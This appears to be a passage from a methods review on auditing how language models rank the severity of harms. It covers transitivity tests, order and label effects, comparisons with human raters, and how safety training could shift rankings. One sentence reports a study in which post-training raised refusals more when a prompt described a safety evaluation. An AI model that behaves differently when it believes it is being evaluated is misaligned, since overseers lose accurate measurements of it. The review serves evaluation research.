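Seven violations make 21 pairs. Each model compared every pair in both orders and produced 12 sets of 21 answers, for 60 sets across all models. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning and read the answer-token probabilities. In every model, the two answer labels received at least 98% of the probability on average, so refusals hardly affected the results.

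The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed each test. A set fits a decisive ranking if the model follows one ranking with at least 90% probability in every pair.

| Model | Single ranking (weak transitivity) | Decisive ranking | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
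| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, of 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Single rankings were more consistent than Wasson and colleagues suggest when they conclude that the models' orderings were mostly weak or unstable. Only 0.24% of the possible patterns of 21 choices form a ranking, so models answering at random would almost never have passed. Most of the failures were also slight. Of the 24 sets that failed, 15 had only one circular triad out of 35, which gives a coefficient of consistence of 0.93. No set had more than five circular triads, while random answers would average almost nine.

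The mixture test is very strict when a model is nearly certain. If A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, A must beat C at least 98% of the time to pass. A model that chose A over C 92% of the time would fail, though its ranking would be clear. Llama 4's only decisive set failed the test. The low total of 13 shows that Thurstone and Bradley-Terry scales rarely match these probabilities exactly, but the models may still have a usable ranking.

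### How much the order of the options matters

Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the list of circular triads, in 26 of 30 cases (six blocks for each of five models). This count treats a swap between neighbours the same as a completely different ranking, so it doesn't show how large the changes were.

The published rankings show the effect of option order in the 14 cases where both orders produced a ranking. For GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, reversing the options changed which item ranked higher in at most three of the 21 pairs. For Grok, Gemini and Llama 4, it did so in at least 17. Each of these three models had a block in which 20 of the 21 pairs switched, almost reversing the ranking.

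These reversals are hard to explain as a preference for the first option. A ranking inverts only if the model gives the same label in both orders for nearly every pair. A preference for the first option would cause this only if the first layout listed the violations in nearly the same order as the resulting ranking. That would be an odd coincidence, since GPT-5.2 gave broadly similar rankings in both orders. The analysis may instead have mixed up the labels in the reversed runs for these three models, which would also invert the rankings. This is only an inference from the published rankings, but other researchers could check it because the probabilities are public. A mix-up wouldn't affect the totals in the table, since an inverted ranking is still a ranking, but it would make the order effects look much larger than they are.

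An order effect can also look like a consistent ranking. If an auditor lists the harms alphabetically and always shows the earlier one first, a model that always picks the first option will rank them in alphabetical order. Its answers will contain no circular triads and will pass every test above. Showing each pair in both orders reveals the problem, but only if the auditor compares the two sets of answers before averaging them.

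### What averaging can create

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 sets and repeated the tests. Four of the five models now passed both the single-ranking test and the mixture test, and all four ranked violations of physical care first and violations of loyalty last. Gemini passed the mixture test on the averages even though none of its individual sets had passed it.

The averages make the models look more orderly than they were. The averaged rankings of DeepSeek, Grok and Gemini don't appear in any of those models' individual sets. The paper reports this of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking appears in both orders of its fourth block.

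Averaging makes the mixture test easier to pass for two reasons. An average of sets that pass must also pass, because it is a larger mixture. Averaging can also produce a pass from sets that fail, for example when two sets are near mirror images and their averages lie close to 50%, where the test is easy to pass.

Averaging across wordings can also create a contradiction. Suppose that with one wording, a model calls assault worse than fraud 90% of the time, fraud worse than burglary 60%, and assault worse than burglary 90%. With another wording, the percentages are 20, 90 and 0. Each wording gives a consistent ranking, but the averages are 55, 75 and 45, which put assault above fraud, fraud above burglary, and burglary above assault.

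Some of the variation between blocks comes from differences in the acts being compared, not from inconsistency in the model. The violation of physical care is trapping cats in one block and hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler in another. A model can reasonably rank these acts differently relative to the other acts in their blocks. Averaging the rankings across blocks gives a ranking of moral principles, but a severity audit needs a ranking of particular harms.

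### Does breaking strong transitivity reveal several rankings?

Chawla, Thompson and Young, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that models' contradictions come from several internally consistent rankings. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four tasks. The models had to choose which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected people's answers to such dilemmas.

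For each group of three items, the researchers measured how far the percentages fell short of strong transitivity, then averaged the shortfalls. Sampling noise would produce some shortfall even in a model with a single scale, so they simulated how much to expect. They did this separately for each combination of wording and order. The typical excess over the simulations ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city sizes, to about 9 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

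They conclude that no single ordering can explain the answers if the noise is identically distributed, meaning that every item's perceived value varies by the same amount and in the same way. They also state that all Thurstone models satisfy strong transitivity, but this is true only of models that assume identically distributed noise, such as Case V.

Suppose harms A, B and C have scale values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and dispersions of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. A might be a vague item like "assault", while B and C are precise descriptions. Thurstone's law predicts that A beats B 57% of the time and B beats C 99.98% of the time, but that A beats C only 63% of the time. Strong transitivity would require A to beat C at least 99.98% of the time. The choices fall short by 37 percentage points even though they follow a single ordering, because A is vaguer than the other items. *Utility Engineering* also fits a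 separate variance to each outcome, so violations of strong transitivity wouldn't show that a single ordering can't explain a model's choices.

Moderate transitivity would be a better test. The example passes it, because 63% is above the smaller percentage, 57%. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) lists probit models, which use normally distributed errors as Thurstone's law does, among those that satisfy moderate transitivity. Unequal dispersions therefore can't explain a violation if the errors are normal and independent. Transitivity can fail when the errors aren't normal, as *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) illustrates using dice with different means and variances.

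At least some of the violations are too severe for unequal dispersions to explain. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. These choices form a cycle, which violates even weak transitivity. The average shortfall doesn't show how common such cycles are, because it combines them with milder violations.

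Chawla and colleagues tried to rule out order effects by fixing the order of the options, but this doesn't remove a preference for the first option. Suppose a model has one Bradley-Terry scale, with kidnapping at 2, robbery at 1 and burglary at 0, and adds 0.8 to whichever harm is listed first. If the auditor always uses alphabetical order, the model picks kidnapping over robbery 86% of the time, robbery over burglary 55% and kidnapping over burglary 77%. Strong transitivity requires at least 86% for the last pair. The model falls short despite having a single scale, because kidnapping is listed first against robbery but second against burglary.

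The answer labels could cause a similar problem. The procedure gave each item in a pair a random letter and kept it for every wording and both orders. A model biased towards certain letters would therefore favour the same item throughout that pair's comparisons. Using new random letters for each prompt would fix this.

### What the mixture model adds

The researchers then fitted a mixture Bradley-Terry model, which allows up to five scales. For each answer, it picks scale k with probability πk. It then flips a coin with probability αk and otherwise follows that scale. The probability of choosing item i over item j is therefore

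P(i over j) = Σ πk [αk/2 + (1 − αk) / (1 + e^−(uik − ujk))],

where uik is the value of item i on scale k. They withheld a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers to those pairs. The mixture did as well as or better than single-scale models in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives.

This is good evidence that a single Bradley-Terry scale leaves out something systematic. It is weaker evidence that the model has several rankings, because the comparison didn't include a single Thurstone scale with a separate dispersion for each item. On city sizes, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third on two of its scales and 41st on its main one. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion about particular items, but a single scale with a large dispersion for Denver might capture much of it.

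The results from the two parts of the study also don't match in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, where the mixture ended up with only one scale but the answers still broke strong transitivity more than expected. OLMo 3 7B's answers about half-lives had one of the largest excesses, at 7.7 percentage points, but only one scale. So breaking strong transitivity isn't a reliable sign of several rankings. The authors acknowledge that their method can't separate several rankings from correlated errors, and that they have no independent confirmation that the scales are real.

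### Why the studies give different pictures

A mixture helps in one study and usually fails in the other, largely because the studies used different criteria for success. Chawla and colleagues tested whether a mixture predicts better than a single scale, which it can do while still making errors. Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture matches the probabilities almost exactly. Their test allows every mixture that the Bradley-Terry version could produce and many more, but it tolerates little error. They also tested each set separately, while Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to answers pooled over wordings and orders. Pooling makes a mixture more likely to fit, as the averages for Gemini show.

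Both studies found more contradictions than Jaipersaud and Creager, whose single scale matched nearly all of one model's choices. A likely reason is that Jaipersaud and Creager compared harms ranging from a ten-minute delay to one hundred deaths. A preference for the first option can reverse a choice between two similar harms, but it is unlikely to reverse one between a delay and a death. Reversing the order of the options barely changed Jaipersaud and Creager's ranking. Pokharel and colleagues cite an earlier finding that contradictions are more common between items of similar quality, which also supports this explanation.

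This is an inference, because no experiment has varied the spacing of the harms alone. Jaipersaud and Creager also averaged over wordings and orders, which may have hidden disagreements. The model family is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller relative of Jaipersaud and Creager's model, broke strong transitivity on all four of Chawla and colleagues' tasks.

An auditor could test the explanation by running the same checks on harms from a narrow part of the scale. This would also be more useful than another test of harms as far apart as murder and shoplifting, because a model that moderates content or weighs risks will often have to compare harms of similar severity, where its ranking is least certain.

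### What an auditor should report

The auditor should test each combination of wording and presentation order separately before averaging the results. For each combination, the report should give the number of circular triads, the number expected from random answers, and the share of withheld choices that a fitted scale predicts. It should also give the number of pairs that change places between combinations, since a changed ranking could involve one pair or 20. The average is a fair summary if the rankings largely agree; otherwise, the auditor should publish them separately.

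When harms are described at different levels of detail, the auditor should compare a scale that gives every harm the same dispersion with one that gives each harm its own before concluding that the model has several rankings. If neither scale predicts held-out choices well, a mixture of rankings is worth trying.

The auditor should report order effects for each pair, because an average over the whole list can hide a few large reversals among many stable choices. The simplest measure is how often the model picks a harm when it comes first, minus how often it picks the same harm when it comes second. The auditor should also mark every pair in which the model's majority choice changes when the order is reversed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also suggests giving both labels to the same option. Each label should then get half the probability, and any difference between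 them measures the model's preference for a label or position, since the severity is identical.

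## Comparisons of model and human harm judgments

A model can agree with people about harms in several ways. It may rank the harms in the same order, put the same differences in severity between them, or rate each harm as severely as people do. It may also be uncertain about the same pairs that people disagree on. Many studies report only a correlation, which can be high even when a model differs from people in most of these ways.

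The table shows invented scores out of 100 for five crimes, from a group of people and two models.

| Crime | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | 10 | 30 | 2 |
| Burglary | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Arson | 40 | 60 | 51 |
| Kidnapping | 60 | 80 | 52 |
| Murder | 80 | 100 | 55 |

Both models rank the crimes exactly as people do, so Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only positions, is 1 for each. But model A scores every crime 20 points higher than people do. Model B's average score matches people's, but its spacing doesn't. It puts murder 5 points above burglary, while people put it 60 points above. If an auditor counted every score over 45 as grave, two crimes would be grave by people's scores, three by model A's and four by model B's.

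Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, would reveal model B's error, with a value of 0.68. It would still be 1 for model A, because changing a scale's zero or unit doesn't affect it. *Machine individuality* (2026) relies on this property to compare models' ratings of words on a scale from −3 to 3 with human ratings from 0 to 1. To detect ratings that are too high or too low overall, an auditor has to give people and models the same scale and report the average difference as well as the correlation.

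Forced choices can't reveal such an error, because they establish only agreement about which harm is worse, but they do show whether a model's choices are as divided as people's. Suppose 55% of people call fraud worse than burglary and a model picks fraud 99% of the time. The majority answers match, but the model's choices don't reflect the split among people.

Models and people can also give the same answers for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that several models matched the majority of human annotators on moral labels with a kappa of about 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.755 on a related version of kappa. A model can match a majority better than people match each other because a majority vote removes much of the variation between individuals. Yet the models and the annotators gave different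 moral grounds for their labels. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models, object that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments of carefully chosen scenarios. In a severity audit, a model might rank crimes by damage while people rank them by blame. The two rankings could agree on one list of crimes and differ on another, especially if the second list includes failed attempts and accidents.

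### How noise limits a correlation

Human averages vary with who happens to be on the panel, and this limits how well any model can match them. If reliability is the share of the variation in the averages that isn't due to such chance, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability.

If the human panel's average ratings have a reliability of 0.81, a model that perfectly matched the average of an unlimited panel would correlate with them at only 0.9. Noise in the model's own answers lowers the correlation further in the same way.

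Some human ratings are so reliable that noise in them hardly matters. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between models' and people's moral ratings on one set of items. Correlations that high would be very unlikely unless the human averages were almost free of noise. But Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, scored 0.97 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.99, so the test barely separates models of very different ability.

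### High correlations, wrong ratings

A study led by Matthew Grizzard and published in *Scientific Reports* found that two OpenAI models' predictions of people's moral ratings correlated highly with the actual ratings but still contained large errors. According to Ohio State University's account of the study, *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), 940 people rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, and the models then predicted the average ratings. The predictions differed clearly from the averages in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

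Those 52 gaps may mostly come from a single fault. A model that exaggerates in both directions stretches the whole scale without changing the ranking. An auditor could test for this by fitting a straight line from the model's ratings to people's and counting the gaps that remain. If few remained, stretching would explain most of the gaps and would be easy to correct.

The models also gave many situations the same score. One model used nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the average human ratings had 57 different values. This is partly because an average over many people can fall almost anywhere between two whole numbers. One person would also use few distinct scores. However, the models gave identical scores to situations that people rated very differently. Paired choices or probability-weighted scores could separate some of these ties.

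OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in 2022 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current models, but the warning about correlations applies to models of any age.

### Stereotypes rated by 23 models

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) compared people's harm judgments with those of GPT-4o and 22 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They first had the models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as a low income, and left the model to supply the rest. They then found 1,580 associations between attributes that appeared together at least twice as often as expected, including Jewish characters with financial jobs and women with administrative ones.

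Next, 247 people in the UK each rated 50 associations from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that the association reinforces a harmful stereotype. The 23 models answered the same question three times for every association. This isn't quite a severity rating, since people who are sure that a stereotype does harm could answer "strongly agree" whether they think the harm is slight or great.

The average ratings of the 23 models had a rank correlation of 0.62 and a Pearson correlation of 0.64 with people's ratings. Individual models had lower correlations, from 0.46 for Grok 4 to 0.59 for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, because averaging the models cancels many of the differences between them.

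Noise in the human ratings explains part of the shortfall. About eight people rated each association, and their ratings typically had a standard deviation of 1.00, so chance adds about 1.00²/7.9, or 0.13, to the variance of the human averages. The total variance of those averages was 0.59², or 0.35. By this rough calculation, only about 64% of the variation would persist with a new panel, and no set of ratings could be expected to correlate with the human averages at much above 0.80. With a very large panel, the models' correlation of 0.64 would rise to about 0.80, which still leaves real disagreement.

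On average, the models' ratings were 0.11 points below people's. They were 0.13 to 0.31 points lower for stereotypes involving age, religion, immigration status, education, income, employment, marital status, political orientation, or living in a city or the country. They were 0.12 points higher for gender and 0.15 points higher for gender alignment, which covers whether someone is transgender.

These gaps are small on a five-point scale, but the human averages were also close together. A gap of 0.31 is about half their standard deviation, which is enough to reorder many associations that people rate similarly. The list of attributes also makes the pattern look broader than it may be, because each association counts under both of its attributes. For example, underrating a link between low income and poor education lowers the results for both income and education.

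Models from different companies varied more in the overall level of their ratings. Le Jeune and colleagues fitted a straight line for each model to predict its rating from people's average rating. For each company with more than one model, the table gives the mean slope of these lines and the ratings they predict for a mild and a more harmful stereotype.

| Company | Models | Slope | Rating where people average 2 | Rating where people average 4 |
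|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Mistral | 2 | 0.94 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0.73 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Alibaba | 3 | 0.99 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Google | 4 | 0.94 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

OpenAI's models rated a mild stereotype about one point higher than Google's did, although both companies' ratings correlated with people's about equally well. A moderator who removed everything rated 3 or more would get quite different results depending on which company's models they used. Subtracting each model's own average removed most of the differences between companies, but models from nearly every company still rated the same attributes too high or too low.

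Noise in the human averages flattens the line, so most slopes below 1 here don't mean that a model separates mild stereotypes from harmful ones less than people do. If only 64% of the variation in the human averages is real, a model that matched an unlimited panel exactly would have a slope of 0.64. All but two of the 23 models had steeper slopes, so most of them probably separate the associations more than people do. The models' averages also had a wider spread than the human ones, with a standard deviation of 0.76.

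Le Jeune and colleagues note that the overrated attributes are those fairness research has historically focused on. Safety training is a plausible cause, but the study included no models from before that training. The pattern makes it risky to have models screen their own output, because stereotypes about education, employment and income were also among the harmful ones they produced most.

### How agreement grows with more judges

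Le Jeune and colleagues asked for ratings, whereas *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model choices, which is closer to a severity audit. The benchmark scores models on 15,000 questions and penalises a wrong answer according to the harm it could do. Its ranking of the questions by harm comes from judges who saw four at a time. Each judge assumed that an ordinary adult would rely on a wrong answer, then picked the questions where this would do the most and the least harm. These two picks settle five of the six pairs among the four questions, so the method needs fewer judgments than showing each pair separately.

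Language models from several companies did most of the judging. To check them, 25 master's and PhD students judged a sample of 1,500 questions, with about 12 judgments for each question. The researchers fitted one Bradley-Terry scale to the students' choices and another to the models'. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71.

Agreement grew when the researchers added judgments from more students and held the models' ranking fixed, and also when they added model judgments and held the students' ranking fixed. The formula for noise predicts both results. In the *StereoTales* data, the same calculation gives an expected correlation of about 0.51 with three raters per association, 0.64 with eight and 0.75 with 30, with no change in the underlying judgments of the models or the public. Correlations from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used similar numbers of judges.

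Averaging the judgments of more models doesn't remove errors that the models share. If every model underrates harm to poor people, the averaged ranking will be more stable but have the same error. An auditor therefore can't treat agreement among models as a substitute for asking people.

Some of the 0.71 correlation may also come from easy contrasts, since anyone would expect an error about medicine to do more harm than one about trivia. Lei and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the models' scores among questions from the same source, which preserves the differences between sources. None of 9,999 shuffles produced a correlation as high as the real one. Models and students must therefore agree to some extent about questions within a source. The test doesn't measure how much they agree, but separate correlations for medical and legal questions would.

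The comparison is also limited because a rank correlation with the students can support the order of the benchmark's costs but not their ratios, which the benchmark relies on heavily. The benchmark converts a Bradley-Terry value u into a cost proportional to e^u, so if the fitted odds are 9 to 1 that one error is worse than another, the first is assigned nine times the cost. The resulting costs range from 0.07 to 105. But the odds reflect how consistently judges chose one error, and judges could be nearly unanimous about a small difference.

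### Separating leniency from ranking

A language model that calls more things harmful than people do may apply a harsher standard, or it may rank harms differently. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) separates these possibilities for hate speech using a Rasch model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model that handles ratings. In the dataset it uses, 11,143 people had rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, such as whether a comment is insulting, is dehumanising or calls for violence. Nine language models answered the same questions about some of the comments.

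For any two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the Rasch model assumes that

ln(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k,

where p_k is the probability of the more hateful answer and p_(k−1) that of the milder one. The comment's hatefulness is θ, and δ is how much it takes for raters to endorse that question, which is more for genocide than for disrespect. The step between the two answers is τ_k. The remaining term, α, belongs to the rater. Sachdeva and Boudol call it severity, but a higher value means that the rater is slower to call a comment hateful, so it measures leniency. If one rater's α is 0.7 higher than another's, the odds of the more hateful answer are about half as large for every comment. Since α lowers the odds equally for all comments, it can't change their order.

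The nine models ranked comments much as people did. A scale fitted only to their answers on up to 5,990 comments had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the human scale. But all nine were less lenient than the median person when the researchers placed them on the human scale using 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. Comparing only how often people and models flag comments would have made the models look worse at judging hate speech, even though much of the difference was in their thresholds. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more lenient.

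Ten questions per comment give a less noisy score than one, and the comments ranged from supportive to genocidal. Both make a high correlation easier to reach, so the 0.916 doesn't mean that models are better at judging hate speech than stereotypes.

Leniency also varied. All nine models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general leniency predicted, but they were mostly less ready to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. The researchers' reading of individual cases suggests that models take the most serious questions more literally. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models significantly more lenient. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of the milder answer rose by a factor of 1.84. An auditor should therefore give people and models the questions in the same order.

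Differences between target groups matter more, because they can change the ranking. All nine models were more likely to flag comments about Muslims than their general leniency predicted, and most were less likely to flag comments about gay people. A model with both tendencies will rank a comment attacking Muslims above an equally hateful one attacking gay people. Of the 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 showed a significant difference of this kind. Paired comparison would suit an audit because it would cancel a model's general leniency but preserve these differences.

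Models were harsher than people about hate speech and slightly more lenient about stereotypes. In a third study, *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that people judged more chatbot replies harmful than any of three large models did. Whether models are harsher or more lenient than people seems to depend on the material, the question and the people, so an auditor should measure leniency in each audit.

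### Which people to compare a model with

All these comparisons depend on the human panel. Mishra and colleagues compared the same crowd ratings of AI-generated images with two references. They checked whether the share of images that the reference counted as unsafe rose with each step up in a group's harm score. Groups of Latinx and East Asian raters did worst when the reference was trained raters following guidelines, while groups of Black raters did worst when it was the rest of the crowd. The researchers suggest that the guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalised groups that the crowd's judgment misses.

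The researchers had changed only what they compared the raters with. A model could likewise seem to misjudge severity when compared with one panel but not another. Standard measures such as Kendall's rank correlation mostly missed these differences, because they track whether raters separate safe images from unsafe ones, not whether every higher score means greater severity.

Expert judgment is the best standard for how much damage an act does. A pharmacist, unlike most of the public, knows which dosing error could kill. Expertise is less helpful for deciding how much blame someone deserves, and experts on one harm may know little about another. An expert panel can also be very small. Atil and colleagues had 17 pairs of students rank the harmfulness of replies from three small models, and two of the researchers served as the experts for 85 of the prompts. On a 0-to-1 measure of overlap between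 rankings, the experts scored 0.66 with the students and between 0.44 and 0.57 with three large models from 2024. The large models agreed most with each other, at 0.68 to 0.78.

The paper concludes that the models fall short of people, which is clearly true when they are compared with the experts. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overlap with the students was 0.67, as high as the experts' own. Whether that model ranks harm as well as a person therefore depends on which human group it is compared with.

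A national panel makes sense when a model will work within one country's laws or moderate content for its public. It also fits the criminologists' view that seriousness reflects the judgment of ordinary citizens. But a model that agrees with one nation's public may not agree with another's. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) correlated models' moral scores with survey answers country by country. On the World Values Survey, one Gemma model correlated strongly with public opinion in many countries, while some large Llama models had near-zero or negative correlations. On a Pew survey, no model did well in every country.

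Le Jeune and colleagues chose a national panel because, they argue, raters from cultures with opposing views would have produced polarised ratings and weakened the signal. But their panel, which was 89.9% White, may have missed stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise as harmful. They acknowledge that a different panel could also change the list of attributes the models underrate.

If opinions are polarised, an auditor may want to keep each group's ranking separate and report the model's agreement with each. This would reveal a model that matches the majority's ranking but not a minority's, which a single average cannot do. It also makes the strongest findings easier to identify, because a model that ranks a harm lower than every group does has probably misjudged it by any reasonable standard.

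Comparing a model with several groups separately takes many more raters than comparing it with one pooled group. If Le Jeune and colleagues had split their eight raters per association into two groups of four, the highest correlation expected between a model and either group would have fallen from about 0.80 to 0.68. A small group can then look poorly represented because its averages are noisier, so an auditor should estimate this limit for each group before comparing them. When the groups disagree and the model has to give one answer, someone still has to decide whose judgment counts for that use, and the auditor should state that choice next to the result.

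## Comparisons before and after safety training

Safety training might explain why the models that Le Jeune and colleagues studied overrated the harm of some stereotypes and underrated that of others. Testing this would require at least two versions of the same model and a definition of distortion that allows the results to disprove the explanation.

To call a change in a harm's place on the severity scale a distortion, the auditor has to show that the harm moved relative to other harms, that safety training caused the move, and that the harm ended up further from a stated standard. The standard might be a human survey or an expert panel, but the auditor should choose it before looking at the results, because almost any change is a distortion by some standard.

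Other changes can look like a distortion. Training often makes a model answer more decisively. Like lowering the temperature, this stretches the whole scale, widening every gap between harms without changing their order. Training can also correct a harm's position by moving it closer to where people put it.

A change in the model's willingness to answer is harder to spot. Suppose that before training, a model calls fraud worse than a racial slur in 65 of 100 replies and the slur worse in 35. After training, it refuses 40 times, all in cases where it would have picked fraud. An auditor who discards refusals now counts 25 replies for fraud and 35 for the slur. The model seems to have started ranking the slur as worse, although its severity judgments haven't changed.

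Refusal rates can change this much. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, on the same requests. Post-training raised the refusal rate by 34 percentage points when the prompt described a safety evaluation, by 19 when it described real use, and by 22 when it described neither.

### Linking the two scales

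The auditor can't subtract a harm's old scale value from its new one, because each scale has its own zero and unit. The two scales first have to be linked through anchors, which are harms that the auditor has no reason to think safety training moved. If the anchors keep their relative positions, their new values will follow a straight line:

new value = a + b × old value,

where a is the shift in the zero point and b is the stretch. The line predicts where every other harm should be if training changed nothing except the zero and the unit. A harm that is far off the line has moved relative to the anchors.

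The table gives an invented example with three anchors.

| Harm | Before training | Predicted after | Observed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a bicycle (anchor) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Burgling a house (anchor) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Breaking a pedestrian's leg by drunk driving (anchor) | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Defrauding someone of $500 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Shouting a racial slur at a stranger | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

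The anchors go from 0, 2 and 3 to 0, 3 and 4.5, so the scale has stretched by a factor of 1.5. Fraud rises from 1.4 to 2.1, as the line predicts. The slur should have risen from 1.0 to 1.5 but is at 2.7, which is 1.2 higher than predicted on the new scale, or 0.8 on the old one. Subtracting the old scores from the new ones would have hidden this shift, because the slur rose by 1.7 and the drunk driving case by a similar amount, 1.5.

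The slur also outranks fraud now. Before safety training, fraud ranked 0.4 higher, which under Case V means the model chose fraud as worse 66% of the time. Stretching that gap alone would have raised the figure to 73%, but the model now chooses the slur as worse 73% of the time.

The slur moved from 1.0 to the equivalent of 1.8 on the old scale. To judge whether this is a distortion, the auditor has to compare both positions with human judgments linked to the same anchors. If people put the slur at 1.1, the model's error grew from 0.1 to 0.7, and the change is a distortion if safety training caused it. If people put it at 1.7, the error shrank from 0.7 to 0.1, and the change is a correction. In general, the error grew if people put the slur below 1.4, the midpoint between the model's old and new positions, and shrank if they put it above.

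The auditor also has to rule out chance. If every scale value has a standard error of 0.2, the slur's distance from its predicted value has a standard error of √(0.2² + (1.5 × 0.2)²), or 0.36, ignoring error in the line. A distance of 1.2 is 3.3 times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But on a list of 100 harms, about five will be more than two standard errors from the line by chance, so an auditor who tests the whole list needs a stricter threshold.

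The old values contain errors too. Ordinary regression ignores them, which makes the line too shallow, so severe harms would seem to have risen. Deming regression allows for error in both sets of values. Jaipersaud and Creager used it to compare the short versions of their conflicts with the fictional scenarios. The slope was 1.10, so adding the story barely widened the spread of the model's answers.

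The anchors are the weakest part of the method. Any two anchors will fit a line, so the auditor needs at least three, preferably many more, spread over the whole scale and several types of harm. Even then, if training raised all the anchors equally, they would still fit a line, and the harms whose ratings did not change would seem to have dropped. Stone's comparison with Thurstone had the same problem, because both studies set vagrancy at zero.

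Test designers use this method to find questions that are unexpectedly hard for one group, a problem called differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applied it to language models' answers to maths problems in different languages. The researchers used the 63 problems with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors and tested the other 187 for shifts relative to English. Between 34% and 63% had shifted significantly, depending on the language. If a severity audit flagged that many harms, the auditor should suspect the anchors before concluding that training moved each harm separately. It is also better to choose anchors in advance than to pick those that look stable in the same data, since some will look stable by luck.

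If the anchors don't fit a line at all, the comparisons may measure different things in the two versions. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes the requirement of measurement invariance, which is that two respondents with the same level of the measured trait should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. If a base model treats "worse" as "more illegal" and its post-trained version treats it as "more offensive", a shift in the slur's position doesn't show that the model's view of slurs changed.

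### How safety training could move a single harm

Safety training rarely includes questions about which of two harms is worse. It mostly teaches the model what to output, so any change in how the model ranks harms by severity would be a side effect. This could happen in at least three ways, each of which would produce a different pattern on the severity scale.

Binary labels are one possible cause. If the training data marks each request or reply as either safe or unsafe, a slur and a plan for a bombing get the same label. Training then teaches the model to distinguish them from safe material but not from each other. Harms with the same label would move closer together on the scale, and the gap between safe and unsafe items would widen.

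Uneven coverage in the safety data could also change where a harm ranks. A developer might include thousands of examples that condemn hate speech and only a few that condemn invoice fraud. Harms that are common in the data would then rise relative to equally serious ones that are rare.

Developers often write separate rules for each category of harm. Rules for hate speech can identify the worst remarks, and rules for privacy the worst leaks, but neither set compares remarks with leaks. Safety training could therefore move a whole category up or down a model's severity ranking without changing the order within that category. Jaipersaud and Creager found that adjusting for categories hardly improved their predictions of when a model would do harm, but they studied only one trained model.

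OpenAI has made a change to its training that is relevant to the first of these causes. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that the company's earlier models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. One of those models, o3, fully answered a technical question about igniting a firework compound from a distance, but refused when the user asked for the same information more bluntly.

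The newer method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the model's reply instead. During reinforcement learning, which makes replies with higher scores more likely, the score is

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both factors between 0 and 1. A reply that fully complies with the content policy gets a safety score of 1, a minor or borderline violation gets something in between, and a severe violation gets 0. Suppose a detailed answer has a helpfulness of 1 but a safety score of 0.6, while a more general answer has a helpfulness of 0.7 and a safety score of 1. The general answer earns 0.7 and the detailed one 0.6, so training favours the general one.

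To test safe-completion training, researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in the type of safety training. When the safe-completion version produced something unsafe, the harm was usually less severe. Human reviewers rated a third fewer of its replies as clearly unsafe, and it was also more helpful. The improvements from o3 to GPT-5 were larger, but those models differ in many other ways.

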